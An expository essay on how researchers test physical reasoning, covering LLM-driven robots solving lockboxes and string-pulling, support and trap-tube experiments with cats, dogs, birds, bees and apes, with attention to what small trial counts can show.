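For *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) mounted two sliding bars and two rotating handles on a wooden panel in front of a robot arm. Each part had two positions, and the goal was to move the leftmost handle within 20 steps. OpenAI's language model o1 chose which part to try, and separate software controlled the arm's gripping and pulling. A written prompt described the puzzle, the goal and the layout, but not which part locked which.

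After each act, o1 received a colour photograph, a photograph with added depth information, or an exact written list of positions. It succeeded in eight trials out of ten with each kind of input. With photographs it reached that level by step 11, and with the exact list only by step 15. Yet it misjudged about 22 per cent of outcomes from the photographs and only about 5 per cent from the list. (The errors with the list are strange in themselves, because there was nothing to misperceive. Zenkri and Brock think that o1 most likely made up changes that had not happened.)

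With only ten trials per condition, a gap of four steps could be due to chance, so Zenkri and Brock moved to a simulated lockbox, with 30 trials at each setting and a cheaper model, GPT-4o. After each act, GPT-4o received a written report of the result, but with a set probability the report was the opposite of what had happened. When all the reports were true, the model solved the box in 23.3 per cent of trials. The success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that figure when 40 per cent of the reports were false, and fell again when more were false.

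False reports probably helped by breaking up repetition. With truthful reports, GPT-4o repeated some sequence of three or more acts in about 80 per cent of trials. When a part does not move, the description stays the same, and the model tends to repeat its choices. A false report makes the situation look new. Repetition was least common at the 40 per cent setting, and success was lower where repetition was more common. This is a correlation, however, and GPT-4o's habits may not explain o1's.

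The result undermines any claim that GPT-4o was working out the locks. A learner that infers dependencies from outcomes should do worse when the reported outcomes are false. If half the reports were false, they would carry no information about whether a part had moved. GPT-4o did best when its reports were close to that uninformative, so it can't have been getting much out of the truthful ones. Zenkri and Brock likewise conclude that the higher success rate is not a sign of stronger reasoning, and that a success rate can reflect errors that happen to help.

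They also note that both models are out of date. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in a simulated kitchen, where the model itself steers the arm from camera images. One of the ten tasks is a puzzle box whose bolts block one another in an order that the model has to discover. Across all ten tasks, the best model succeeded in 24 per cent of episodes. The strongest models could perform most of the required movements when Liu and colleagues supplied the hidden information, so clumsiness was not the main cause of failure. The models often stopped exploring too early, and most of them learned poorly by trial and error. The overall score covers very different tasks, such as searching a dark kitchen, so it doesn't show how well any model handles locks.

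### Robots with a rule for exploring

Zenkri and Brock also ran a hand-written rule on their lockbox. It succeeded every time and took fewer steps than o1. Li, Zenkri and colleagues derived the rule by watching people solve simulated lockboxes (*A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems*, 2024). The robot tries every part once and sorts the parts into free and locked. It then sets the free parts to some combination of positions and tries the locked ones again. Whenever a locked part moves or a free one jams, it updates the two lists and carries on.

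The rule solved every simulated box with four to seven parts. Li and colleagues compared it with a reinforcement learning program trained on 10,000 random boxes of each size, which solved only 3.2 per cent of the seven-part boxes. When the program succeeded, it used fewer steps than the rule, which suggests that it had learned efficient solutions to familiar arrangements but no general way to explore new ones.

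Older robots came closer to inferring the mechanism explicitly. In *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering* (2014), a robot assigns a probability to each possible dependency between a cabinet's key and its drawer, then chooses the test with the largest expected effect on those probabilities. *H-SAUR* (2022) describes a program that records which part a stuck part has collided with and builds a tree of which parts must move first. In all these systems, however, the programmers supplied the idea that parts can lock one another, so the systems only had to determine which parts locked which.

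On the physical panel, the basic robot solved the box in three trials out of ten using the rule, and in nine out of ten after Li and colleagues improved its grip. The reasoning was identical both times. An observer who saw only the successes and failures might have concluded that the improved robot understood locks better, and it is easy to make the same mistake about a cockatoo that has just learned to turn a wheel.

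### What the shared puzzle allows

A lockbox lets researchers compare the order in which different learners try the parts, and whether they go back to a stuck part before anything else has moved. Retries need to be compared with care, because a bird that pushes the bar and feels no movement may have pushed badly, which makes a second try reasonable. The simulation carried out GPT-4o's choices perfectly, so the model had no such reason to retry.

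The totals are not comparable, because one step for o1 was a complete attempt by a robot to grip and move a part, whereas one contact for a cockatoo was a single touch. The learners' prior experience also differed. Pipin had never had systematic training in removing objects for food, Baum's three birds regularly worked on puzzle boxes, and o1 had learned from a vast amount of human writing. o1 was also told in its prompt that the parts were interlocked and which one to free, while the cockatoos had to discover that the wheel mattered.

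Auersperg's cut screw would be a useful test for the models that work from images. An experimenter could cut the middle out of one lock, leave the ends in place, and record which part the model chooses first. The hand-written rule has a perfect record, but the picture would not help it because it detects what is locked only by pulling.

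## Choosing between strings

When a string lies on a table, the whole mechanism is in view, so Köhler's complaint about Thorndike's boxes does not apply. Pulling a string also takes less skill than getting a wheel off a wooden box. And an experimenter can change which string is correct just by moving the food, which makes it easy to build arrangements in which an animal following a simple rule would pick the wrong string.

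### The rule that each arrangement defeats

An animal can pull a single baited string without knowing anything about the string. *Patterned-String Tasks*, a study of parrots, used two parallel strings, one of them baited, which tests whether the animal pulls to get the food. However, an animal can pass this test by following the proximity rule, which is to pull the string whose end is closest to the food.

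An animal that pulls the string whose near end is closest to the food can fail when both strings slant in the same direction. If they slant to the right and the food is on the left-hand string, the food is straight behind the near end of the empty right-hand string. The animal could still succeed by comparing the two far ends and pulling the left-hand string when the food is on the left, but this rule fails if the strings cross. Hofmann, Cheke and Clayton (2016), in *Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica) solve multiple-string problems by the spatial relation*, gave jays this whole series of problems because each rule should produce a different pattern of successes and failures.

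In a broken-string test, both strings have food at the far end, but one has a gap in it. Choosing by distance doesn't work, and neither does choosing a string because it touches food.

| Arrangement | Rule that fails | Rule that still works |
|---|---|---|
| One baited string | None | Pull any string |
| Two parallel strings, one baited | Pull any string | Proximity rule |
| Two slanted strings, food behind the wrong near end | Proximity rule | Pull the left string if the food is on the left |
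| Two crossed strings, one baited | Both of the rules above | Follow the line back from the food by eye |
| Two strings with food, one broken | Pull a string that touches food | Avoid strings with gaps |

### Fifteen cats and a box

In 2009, Whitt and colleagues published the experiment in which cats chose at random between two strings. Their fifteen cats came from animal shelters. The box had a base of 49 by 40 centimetres, clear plastic walls and a wire mesh lid, and pieces of blue rope ran out through a gap at the front. Mashed fish or a small biscuit was at the far end. A cat owner's blog post, *A Small, Informal Cat Causality Cognition Experiment* (2010), quotes this description.

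The cats first practised on a short string. They then faced one long string, two parallel strings, and two crossed strings with a small clear bridge to stop the strings tangling. According to Vitale Shreve and Udell, the cats had ten attempts to pull the correct string, presumably ten with each arrangement.

All fifteen cats got the food when there was one string, but none consistently chose the baited string when there were two in parallel. With crossed strings, one cat consistently chose the wrong string and the other fourteen performed at chance. Whitt and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that cats understand how strings work. This is a weaker claim than that cats do not understand them, and the difference is important because there were few trials.

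### What ten choices can show

A cat that guesses has an even chance of being right on each choice, so ten choices can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. The cat is right all ten times in one of these and exactly nine times in ten of them. The probability of getting nine or more right by luck is therefore 11 / 1,024, or about 0.011. For eight or more it is 0.055, just over the 5 per cent limit that researchers usually accept. A cat therefore needs at least nine correct choices for researchers to say it was probably not guessing.

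This standard rarely passes a guesser, but it also fails most cats that know something. Suppose a cat really does prefer the baited string and picks it 70 per cent of the time. Its chance of reaching nine is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.121 + 0.028 = 0.149,

so it would fail the test about 85 per cent of the time.

Pooling the cats' choices gives a far more sensitive test. Fifteen cats with ten choices each make 150 choices in total, and if they were all guessing, they would get 90 or more right less than 1 per cent of the time. Requiring 90 correct choices from the group is about as strict as requiring nine out of ten from one cat.

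| Each cat's true success rate | One cat gets 9 or more of 10 | None of 15 cats does | All cats together get 90 or more of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1% | 85% | 1% |
| 60% | 5% | 49% | 53% |
| 70% | 15% | 9% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 38% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

All fifteen cats failed, so it is unlikely that cats in general choose the right string 80 per cent of the time. The result is only weak evidence against a preference of 60 per cent, which a test of the pooled total would detect about half the time.

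Pooling the results treats the cats as alike, which can hide differences between them. If some cats choose a string by what it is attached to and others follow a rule that gives the opposite answer, their choices cancel out. A cat that always pulls the string on its left scores about half, regardless of what it knows.

Coozer (2009), in *Cats and dogs don't understand string theory*, reposted a *New Scientist* report that the cats in the study pulled the correct string less than half the time when there were two. If that is true of the parallel strings, the cats are unlikely to have shared a small preference for the baited string. Cats that chose it 60 per cent of the time would get fewer than 75 out of 150 trials right in only about one in 200 experiments. But the news report doesn't separate parallel strings from crossed ones, where a cat that follows the proximity rule would lower the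 overall success rate.

The cat that kept choosing the wrong crossed string seems to have been following the proximity rule, but it could have been guessing. If all fifteen cats were guessing, the chance that at least one would be wrong nine or more times out of ten is about 15 per cent, though the chance that at least one would be wrong all ten times is only 1.5 per cent. Another ten trials with that cat would have been an easy way to test whether it was guessing.

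### Toys and small treats

Whitt and colleagues suspect that cats enjoy pulling string for its own sake. One way to check this would be to offer cats the same choice with something they don't play with.

The cat owner tried roughly the same test at home with four cats. When the owner tied the treat to the end of a piece of twine, none solved the task or seemed to notice it. The owner then put the food in bright yellow cups on stiff plastic cable ties, and later in the bowl of a white plastic spoon on the twine. With these changes, two cats pulled the correct one of two parallel ties or strings. One of them, Coraline, also had no trouble with crossed strings, while her brother Brodie preferred to play with them.

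This is weak evidence, as the owner admits. Nobody kept a count, and two successes were enough to pass. A cat choosing at random would succeed on both of its first two tries a quarter of the time. But the suspicion behind the experiment is reasonable. Vitale Shreve and Udell note that cats see poorly at short range and compensate with their whiskers, so a biscuit on a rope may be hard for them to pick out.

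The scrub-jay experiments provide better evidence that such details matter. Hofmann and colleagues first put a white lid at the end of each of two parallel strings, with a larva in only one of the lids. Ten birds chose correctly 51 per cent of the time on average, and only one did significantly better than chance. The researchers then removed the empty lid, leaving a choice between a lid with food and a bare string. Five birds went on to the main experiment, and four of them passed the parallel test. The first version alone would have given a result very like the one for cats. The birds had more practice by the second version, and they could have learned to look for the lid instead of the larva, but neither explanation makes the first result a good measure of what jays understand.

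### Dogs, jays and the nearest string

*Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) fail to show understanding of means-end connections* (Osthaus, Lea and Slater, 2005) reports four experiments with pet dogs and a similar box. In the first, sixteen dogs learned to pull a single string that ran straight towards them. When the string ran diagonally, thirteen of them pawed at least once at the barrier directly in front of the food, where there was no string. They did this less as the trials went on.

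The other three experiments gave new groups of dogs two strings. The dogs had ten trials with each slanted arrangement and 20 with each of the others. The jays had 50 trials with each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Dogs correct on more than half their trials | Correct choices by five jays together |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel strings | 22 of 24 (strings close together); 16 of 24 (far apart) | 73% |
| Slanted, food closest to the right near end | 11 of 12 | 87% |
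| Slanted, food closest to the wrong near end | 5 of 12 | 53% |
| Crossed | 0 of 12 | 50% |

Both species did well only where the proximity rule gives the right answer. Even there, the dogs' typical score never exceeded about 70 per cent, so a cat that chose as well as these dogs would usually have failed a ten-trial test. Osthaus and colleagues detected the dogs' preference because they counted how many dogs scored above half, which pools the results across dogs.

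With crossed strings, the dogs chose correctly on about 37.5 per cent of trials. A dog that always followed the proximity rule would never be right, so they must have followed it only some of the time. For example, a dog that used the rule on one trial in four and guessed on the rest would score 37.5 per cent with crossed strings and 62.5 per cent with parallel ones. The dogs did not improve over the 20 trials, although pulling the nearest string first was always wrong. Osthaus and colleagues considered whether the dogs knew which string was right but could not resist the nearest one. They saw no sign of this conflict in the dogs' behaviour.

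The jays failed differently, choosing correctly on close to half of the trials with crossed strings. They may have guessed when the proximity rule and the visible attachment conflicted, or both may have influenced their choices about equally. One jay chose correctly on 33 of 50 trials in the harder slanted arrangement but on 24 of 50 with crossed strings.

In a later experiment, reported in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) can learn to attend to connectivity*, Riemer, Müller and colleagues first tested 34 Border collies with four parallel strings. The dogs that did better than chance then chose between a straight string and a curved one. When the food was on the curved string, it was equally far from both near ends, so the dogs could not use the proximity rule to choose. As a group they chose correctly more often than chance, but only three of 20 passed individually. One of these three then solved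 a broken-string task on its first attempt. The dogs still failed with slanted strings, where following the proximity rule leads to the wrong choice.

So at least some dogs can use the attachment when nothing competes with it. Osthaus and colleagues' arrangements exposed the proximity rule well, but a dog that weakly grasped attachment and strongly preferred the nearest string would have seemed not to grasp attachment at all.

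### Birds and crossed strings

Ravens tend to pull the baited string when the strings are slanted, and they do better than dogs on this task. *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling* (Taylor, Medina and colleagues, 2010) reviews earlier research in which all but one of the ravens failed when the strings were crossed and had the same colour. Five of seven kea, a large New Zealand parrot, chose correctly when the crossed strings had different colours, but only three still did when the colours matched.

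Colour does not affect whether a string is attached, but it makes the string easier to follow by eye. Taylor and colleagues therefore think that the kea used an unbroken visual path as a cue and did not necessarily understand connectivity. Their point applies to crossed strings in general. A person can untangle two phone chargers by following the cables by eye, without knowing that cables carry electricity. An animal might also understand attachment perfectly and still lose track of a string where it crosses another.

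Goffin's cockatoos, the parrots that opened the five-lock box, faced a harder version of the task. Wakonig, Auersperg and O'Hara (2021), in *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo (Cacatua goffiniana)*, hung the strings inside a wire cage, and the birds pulled them up from the top. Seven of twelve birds got the nut on their first attempt with a single string. For the tests with two strings, a board covered the top of the cage. A bird perched in front could see the whole arrangement, but once on top it could see only the containers, through two holes.

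All nine birds learned to choose the baited string when the two strings were parallel, though some needed as many as 310 training trials. When the strings were crossed, two birds refused to pull, and the others chose the wrong string significantly more often than chance. The food now lay beneath the wrong string's hole, and the birds had just spent dozens or hundreds of trials learning to choose the string above the food. They also had to remember the crossing, because they could no longer see it. Wakonig and colleagues accept that the training may have caused the errors and suggest repeating the test with untrained birds and a clear view.

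One bird, Pipin, chose correctly on every crossed-string trial in his first session and then got worse. Each session had only three such trials, so a bird guessing at random would get them all right in the first session one time in eight. Still, trial-and-error learning should produce the opposite pattern, and an average over twelve sessions can hide the early trials, which matter most.

### Seeing the food move

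Some birds pull up a hanging string within seconds of first seeing one. The bird has to pull with its beak, hold the string down with a foot, and repeat this several times. Perceptual feedback could produce this behaviour, although it seems to require a plan.

The rule from the puzzle boxes shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a bird has four possible acts, each with a weight of 1. Only pulling and then stepping on the string raises the food, the bird must do this five times in a row, and anything else lets the string drop. A bird that learns nothing along the way succeeds on its first try with a probability of (1/4)⁵, or once in 1,024. If each rise of the food adds 1 to the weight of the successful act, the probability becomes

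1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56.

If each rise adds 10, it is about one in seven. In a flock of such birds, a few would seem exceptionally intelligent without having planned anything.

Cats may do something similar. Osthaus and colleagues describe how Donald Adams's cats in the 1920s mostly ignored a string until their pawing happened to move the food. They then suddenly began to pull the string deliberately and usually got the food quite quickly.

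Taylor and colleagues tested this explanation by making the food harder to see. They caught twelve wild New Caledonian crows and divided them into three groups of four. The first group began with an ordinary hanging string, and three of the four birds got the meat on the first trial. The group then had to pull a string up through a hole three centimetres wide in a sheet of plywood, so the birds could see the meat only from directly above.

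The crows made ten times as many errors when they lost sight of the meat. If they had a plan, losing sight of it should have made little difference. The share of pulls they followed with a step also fell, from 96 to 56 per cent. They made errors in 63 per cent of attempts when they had not first looked down the hole, compared with 9 per cent when they had.

The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0625 for these comparisons, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the lowest value the test can give with four birds, because the probability that all four get worse by chance is (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625. The size of the drop in performance is more persuasive than the test result.

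A second group began with the plywood and had never pulled a string. These crows either failed or learned by trial and error. A third group was also new to strings but had a mirror beside the apparatus that showed the meat from the side, and two of these four crows did as well as the experienced group. The plywood could have made pulling physically awkward, but the mirror wouldn't have changed that, so awkwardness alone probably doesn't explain the second group's difficulty. However, the third group had already learned to find food with mirrors, and the second group lacked that practice.

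Other results suggest that feedback is not the whole explanation. *On the origins of physical cognition in corvids* (Jacobs, 2017) reports a test of apes, peafowl and several birds of the crow family in which the first pulls did not bring the food any closer. Most of the animals still pulled the string all the way in. But the crows and their relatives seemed to choose between strings at random, so they may have persisted without knowing which string would bring them food. Six of nine cockatoos chose a slack, coiled string with food over a shorter, taut one without, even though the first few tugs on the coiled string moved no weight.

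Experimenters also tested ravens with a string that ran up over a perch and back down, so that the birds had to pull down to raise the food. Ravens with experience of ordinary strings succeeded and beginners did not, which the experimenters took as a sign of some understanding of how the string works. Taylor and colleagues suggest instead that beginners had to look up to handle the string and so could not see the food rising below, while experienced ravens could pull without watching their beaks. In a similar test, green-winged macaws failed even after experience with ordinary strings.

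### Strings with a gap

An animal gets feedback only after it starts to pull, so a choice made before it touches a string is better evidence of understanding. In an earlier experiment, New Caledonian crows that had never pulled strings chose between a loose, winding string and one that was identical except for a missing piece. They showed no preference, and when the slack kept the food from moving, they soon gave up.

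Bastos, Wood and Taylor (2021), in *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task*, tested whether feedback would teach a bird to look for the gap. Seven kea each chose between the two kinds of string 20 times, pulling for a black token they could exchange for food. They were right in 67 of 140 trials. They then practised on a hanging string, which most mastered within two trials, and six took the first test again. This time they were right in 64 of 120 trials, still no better than guessing.

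The practice may have changed what the kea did after choosing a string. In the first test, they switched away from the correct string in 9 of the 67 trials in which they touched it first. In the second, they did so in 1 of 64. When they started with the broken string, they switched to the whole one a little under half the time in both tests. The kea could apparently tell that something was wrong once they pulled, but they did not work it out by looking. Bastos and colleagues also saw them chewing the ends of the strings, so some of their choices may have had nothing to do with the token.

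Bumblebees can pass a broken-string test. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks*, put artificial flowers containing sugar water under a low transparent table. Bees that had never pulled a string chose the connected flower first in 10 of 21 cases. After training with connected strings, 13 of 18 bees chose correctly the first time, and the group made 76 per cent of all its pulls on the connected string. In another group, 17 of 18 bees chose correctly the first time when the broken string pointed straight at its flower.

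Wen and colleagues then tested the limits of this ability. Bees trained with blue or green strings still preferred the connected string when it was white, so they had not just memorised a colour. But when the connected string was coiled, though still attached to its flower, only 11 of 20 bees chose it first. Bees also failed if screens had kept them from seeing the string and flower together during training. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bees had learned an image of a flower joined to a line, and chose whatever looked most like it.

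Without the coiled strings, the bees would have had a better record on connectivity than the kea.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

Kea can pass with crossed strings and fail with broken ones, while trained bees can pass with broken strings and fail with coiled ones. An animal that understood that pulling a string moves only what is attached to it should pass all three tests, as long as it can see the strings and wants the food. Passing one test therefore excludes only the rules that would fail it. The collie that solved the broken-string test when first given it is one of the more promising cases, because it had already passed with curved strings and had no chance to learn the new answer, but it was only one dog out of 34.

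The dogs' errors with crossed strings suggest that they followed the proximity rule. The cats chose at random, which doesn't suggest any particular rule and could mean only that they hadn't seen the food. An animal may also refuse to pull for reasons other than not understanding the string. When the psychologist Irene Pepperberg gave a baited string to four grey parrots, the two that had learned to speak to people asked her to fetch the food instead of pulling.

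Nobody appears to have published a patterned-string test of a machine learning system. One would be easy to run, using photographs of strings for a language model that accepts images, or a simulated arm and rope for a reinforcement learning program. The bee results suggest that the test should keep the attachment the same while the strings coil, cross or change colour, and should count only the first choice in each new arrangement. Otherwise, a program that has learned from thousands of pictures of straight strings could succeed by matching shapes.

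## Supports and traps

Some of the trouble with string tests comes from the string itself, which is thin, can tangle and may be fun to pull. The support problem, which goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget's work on infants, uses a board or a piece of cloth instead. In a version with two boards, the animal can reach the near end of each. One piece of food lies on the far end of one board, and another lies next to the other board. The animal gets food only by pulling the board with food on it.

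An animal could learn to choose the food on the board without understanding support, because that food also touches a board, has board all around it and lies slightly higher than the food beside the board. Experimenters therefore follow the basic problem with transfer tests. In the contact test, the unreachable food touches the side of its board. In the containment test, it lies in a hole in the board, which surrounds the food without supporting it. In the gap test, both boards have a piece missing, and on one of them the gap separates the food from the end that the animal can pull.

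Cats would be good candidates for this problem, since they are probably less keen to play with a board than with a string. There seems to be no well-known experiment that tested cats on it or on the trap tube described below. Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014), in *Dogs learn to solve the support problem based on perceptual cues*, mention apes, monkeys, elephants and kea among the animals tested, but not cats.

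### What dogs learn about boards

In 2011, Friederike Range and colleagues gave 32 dogs the support problem. The dogs usually chose the board with food on it, even when the unreachable food was closer to them. This was surprising because dogs choosing between strings tend to follow the proximity rule.

Müller's team, which included Range, found a likely reason in the training. The dogs had learned to pull by practising with a single board that had food on it, for an average of 22 trials. Pulling a board with food on it was also the correct choice in the test, so they had already been rewarded for it many times.

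The team repeated the basic test with 37 Border collies, but hid the food behind a screen during training. This time the dogs began at chance, with 49.8 per cent correct in the first ten trials. Within 60 trials, thirteen reached the pass mark of either 16 correct out of 20 or 22 out of 30 in consecutive sessions. If all 37 had been guessing, no more than about two would have passed on average, even with repeated chances to pass, so most of the thirteen had learned something.

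To find out what, the team gave these dogs 12 trials of each transfer test, mixed with 12 of the basic problem. Different cues predict different results:

| What the dog goes by | Contact test | Containment test | Gap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food touches a board | Chance | As before | Chance |
| Board surrounds the food | Worse | Worse | Chance |
| Food lies on bright yellow | Worse | As before | Chance |
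| Board is unbroken up to the food | Chance | As before or worse | As before |
| Food lies higher | As before | Chance | Chance |
| Board carries the food | As before | As before | As before |
| **Dogs' actual score** | 72.3% | 60.9% | 41.7% |

The dogs scored 74.5 per cent on the basic problem during this phase, so the contact test barely affected them. They did not score reliably above chance on the containment test, and they scored significantly below chance on the gap test. Müller and colleagues think that many of the dogs had learned to choose the higher piece of sausage. That rule was useless in the containment and gap tests because both pieces were at the same height.

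The dogs probably used several rules, which the averages combine. Three dogs did well individually on the contact test and three on the containment test, but not the same three. The dogs also improved over the 12 containment trials while getting worse at the basic problem, as if they were dropping one cue and trying another. They rarely switched boards after touching one, so perceptual feedback had little influence on their choices.

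The low score on the gap test is harder to explain. The dogs tended to pull the shorter piece of board, which brought them nothing, and dogs in an earlier experiment had also preferred a short, useless string. Perhaps dogs prefer to handle smaller objects. Experience with objects may not help them much. In a later study of pet dogs, whose title begins *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience*, only the first of these appeared to affect how well the dogs solved physical problems.

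Other species also find the gap difficult. Great apes can do better than chance without training, but choose correctly less than 60 per cent of the time. Most of the chimpanzees and kea in earlier studies solved the basic problem within about ten trials, while two Asian elephants needed between 120 and 240. But the kea, like Range's dogs, had seen the correct layout during training.

### New cloths and painted stripes

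Cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, coped better with changes. Hauser and colleagues (1999), in *Problem solving and functional design features*, taught them to choose food on a cloth over food beside one, or a whole cloth over one in two pieces. The researchers then changed the colour, shape, size and texture of the cloth and the food. In most cases the tamarins did as well as before, even on the first trial. They needed extra training for less obvious changes, such as a narrow gap running in a different direction.

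The tamarins had clearly done more than memorise a blue square, but they could have learned "choose food that touches an unbroken cloth", which works for a cloth of any colour. Albiach-Serrano and colleagues suggest that an animal using this kind of rule with strings might be baffled by a large star-shaped cushion in place of the string.

Their own experiment compared two problems that look the same but work differently. In one, two strips of brown paper lay on a blue panel, with food on the far end of one, and the animal could pull the food in. In the other, the strips were only painted on the panel, and the experimenter handed over the food if the animal touched the stripe that led to it. An animal that only follows lines by eye should do equally well on both.

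The strips either crossed or were bent so that they looked like a cross without crossing. The proximity rule works only with the bent strips. Each animal had 36 trials of each kind, and the table shows the median percentage correct:

| Animals | Crossed paper | Crossed paint | Bent paper | Bent paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orangutans | 79.2 | 5.6 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Chimpanzees | 40.3 | 12.5 | 97.2 | 93.1 |
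| All great apes | 66.7 | 16.7 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Ravens and carrion crows | 50.0 | 42.3 | 61.1 | 56.2 |

Fourteen apes, about 60 per cent of those tested, eventually solved the crossed paper strips, and four of the 14 did so as quickly as the pass mark allowed. Only one ape, an orangutan, solved the crossed painted strips, and it had already solved the paper ones. None of the 14 birds solved either task. Albiach-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the apes had some causal knowledge of the problem and that the birds did not.

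The results from the apes that started with the paint support this. They were still doing badly in their last session with it, then did significantly better in their first session with paper. But most of the apes improved with practice, so they did not understand the crossed paper at first sight. Paper also moves when an animal pulls it, and Albiach-Serrano and colleagues accept that this could have drawn the apes' attention and sped up ordinary learning.

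The painted test may also have been a different task for the apes. An ape that touched a painted stripe and waited for a person to hand over the banana might have been asking for it, in which case it made sense to touch the spot nearest the food. This would explain why the apes scored so far below chance with the crossed paint. It would be fairer to compare versions in which the experimenter always hands over the food. The ravens' results have a problem much like that of the cats' results with string, because the ravens often played with the paper.

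In another test, rods hold up a piece of food inside a tube, and the food drops when an animal pulls out the rods beneath it. Pulling every rod also works, so getting the food shows very little. Pulling only the rods under the food is more informative, and 11 of 13 chimpanzees and gorillas did so on their first trial. In *Fairly flexible*, a later study with nearly the same design, 21 of 23 monkeys got the food on their first attempt, but only seven pulled just the rods they needed.

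### How the trap tube works

The trap tube tests whether an animal takes account of a hole that food can fall into. Food lies out of reach inside a clear horizontal tube, and the animal has a stick that fits into either end. A hole in the floor at the middle of the tube opens into a small closed container, the trap.

Suppose the food lies just to the left of the trap. If the animal pushes the stick in from the left, the food slides right and falls into the trap. If it pushes from the right, the food slides left and out of the tube. When the food is to the right of the trap, the animal must push from the left.

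Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of Comprehension of Cause-Effect Relations in Tool-Using Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, gave this problem to four capuchins that already knew how to push food out of a plain tube. Three were still at chance after 140 trials. The fourth, Rb, got 95 per cent of its last 60 trials right. Further tests showed that Rb was following a rule of putting the stick into the end farther from the food. This always works when the trap is in the middle, so Rb could ignore the trap.

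This rule fails if the experimenter puts the food in the middle and the trap to one side, because both ends are then equally far from the food. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) found two chimpanzees whose success did not depend on distance, and took this as a sign that the animals understood what their pushing would do.

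However, the chimpanzees could have just been following a rule of pushing the food away from the trap. To test this, experimenters turn the tube upside down, so that the trap sticks up from the top and food pushed in either direction comes out. An animal that understands the trap no longer has a reason to avoid it, but one that is following the rule will still push the food away from it. Daniel Povinelli's chimpanzees still pushed the food away from the trap, as *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports, and so did Rb.

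### People avoid the harmless trap too

Silva, Page and Silva (2005), in *Methodological–conceptual problems in the study of chimpanzees' folk physics*, gave trap-tube problems to adult humans. In two experiments, the adults also favoured one end of the tube when they had no need to. Adults know that food does not fall upwards, so such a preference can't show that someone fails to understand traps.

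When the trap is upside down it is harmless, and the food comes out of either end, so a person or a chimpanzee with a method that works has no reason to change it. Suppose that 60 per cent of those who understand the trap would still avoid it, compared with 90 per cent of those who follow a rule. Seeing an animal avoid it would then raise the odds that the animal follows a rule, rather than understands the trap, by a factor of only 1.5.

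Results from the inverted tube are not much more informative when the animal stops avoiding the trap. Martin-Ordas and Call (2009), in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, note that turning the tube over changes how it looks as well as how it works. The animal may treat the upside-down tube as a new problem and choose an end at random. The inverted tube therefore can't show whether Povinelli's chimpanzees understood the trap, but the evidence that Rb followed a distance rule doesn't depend on this test.

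Horner and Whiten (2007) found that three- and four-year-old children also struggled with the trap tube and tended to copy an adult's actions whether or not those actions mattered, while five- and six-year-olds could master it.

### Two traps in one tube

In 2006, Amanda Seed and colleagues gave rooks, which belong to the crow family, a task in which they lost food if they moved it the wrong way. The food was in a tube with two traps, only one of which held on to it. In one version, the food could pass over the other trap. In another, it fell through the other trap and the rook could collect it underneath.

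Seven rooks solved both versions. But in both, the trap that kept the food had a black disc at the bottom, so a rook could succeed by pushing the food away from the disc. When Seed and colleagues then gave the birds two more tubes that worked on the same principles but shared no such cue with the earlier ones, only one of the seven did well.

That result is good evidence that most of the rooks had learned a visual cue. The six that failed may still have understood something about holes, because the new tubes also contained unfamiliar parts, such as stoppers. Martin-Ordas and Call suggest that the novelty could have put the birds off.

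The researchers' own solution was to change only the hole. They gave eight apes that had already solved the trap tube an identical-looking tube with no opening into the trap. The apes avoided the real trap in 87 per cent of trials on average and the holeless one in 72 per cent. When they faced the real trap again, they avoided it in 81 per cent.

Martin-Ordas and Call report that four of the eight apes stopped avoiding the trap once it had no hole. However, two of these four still pushed the food away from it in 24 of 36 trials. Although that falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), it does not show that they had stopped. The experiment also has the same weakness as the inverted tube.

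### Solving the problem without a stick

In a trap-tube task, an animal has to control a stick while keeping track of where the food will go. Small changes in how the tool is set up can greatly affect success. In a version of the task on a table, two rakes are already in place behind two pieces of food, and one piece has a hole in its path. Fewer than 10 per cent of chimpanzees learned to choose the right rake within 20 trials. When Girndt and colleagues let apes place a single rake themselves, 74 per cent succeeded within 10 trials.

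Chimpanzees solved the trap problem when Seed and colleagues (2009) removed the tool. They also pushed food into a trap when that released it, so they were not simply avoiding holes. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019), a machine learning paper that draws on these experiments, reports that fewer chimpanzees succeeded with a tube whose ends were blocked, so that the food could leave only through a hole in the floor.

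*The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes* compares apes that used a finger to move food through a maze of traps with apes that used a tool. The apes using a finger did better and planned some of their moves several steps ahead. The apes using a tool did not learn to avoid the traps, but apes that had already learned to avoid them had no particular difficulty when they had to use a tool. Watching the tool and the food at the same time probably takes up attention that an ape needs for learning about the traps.

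An animal's failure to solve a trap task with a stick is therefore weak evidence about what it knows about traps. Similarly, the lockbox robot improved when its engineers gave it a better grip, though the apes seem to be limited by attention rather than skill.

### Cups dragged over a hole

Martin-Ordas and Call also designed a test in which the apes moved nothing. Behind a screen, an experimenter hid food under one of two upside-down cups, then removed the screen and dragged each cup across a platform. One cup passed over an open hole and the other over a hole covered with clear plastic. Food under the cup that crossed the open hole would have fallen through. Nothing fell, so the food had to be under the other cup.

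On the first trial, 22 of 31 apes chose the right cup. If about 13 apes worked out the answer and the other 18 guessed, half of the guesses would be right on average, which would give the same score. When opaque covers closed both holes, only 11 of 31 chose correctly on the first trial, so the apes were probably not smelling the food or reading the experimenter's movements.

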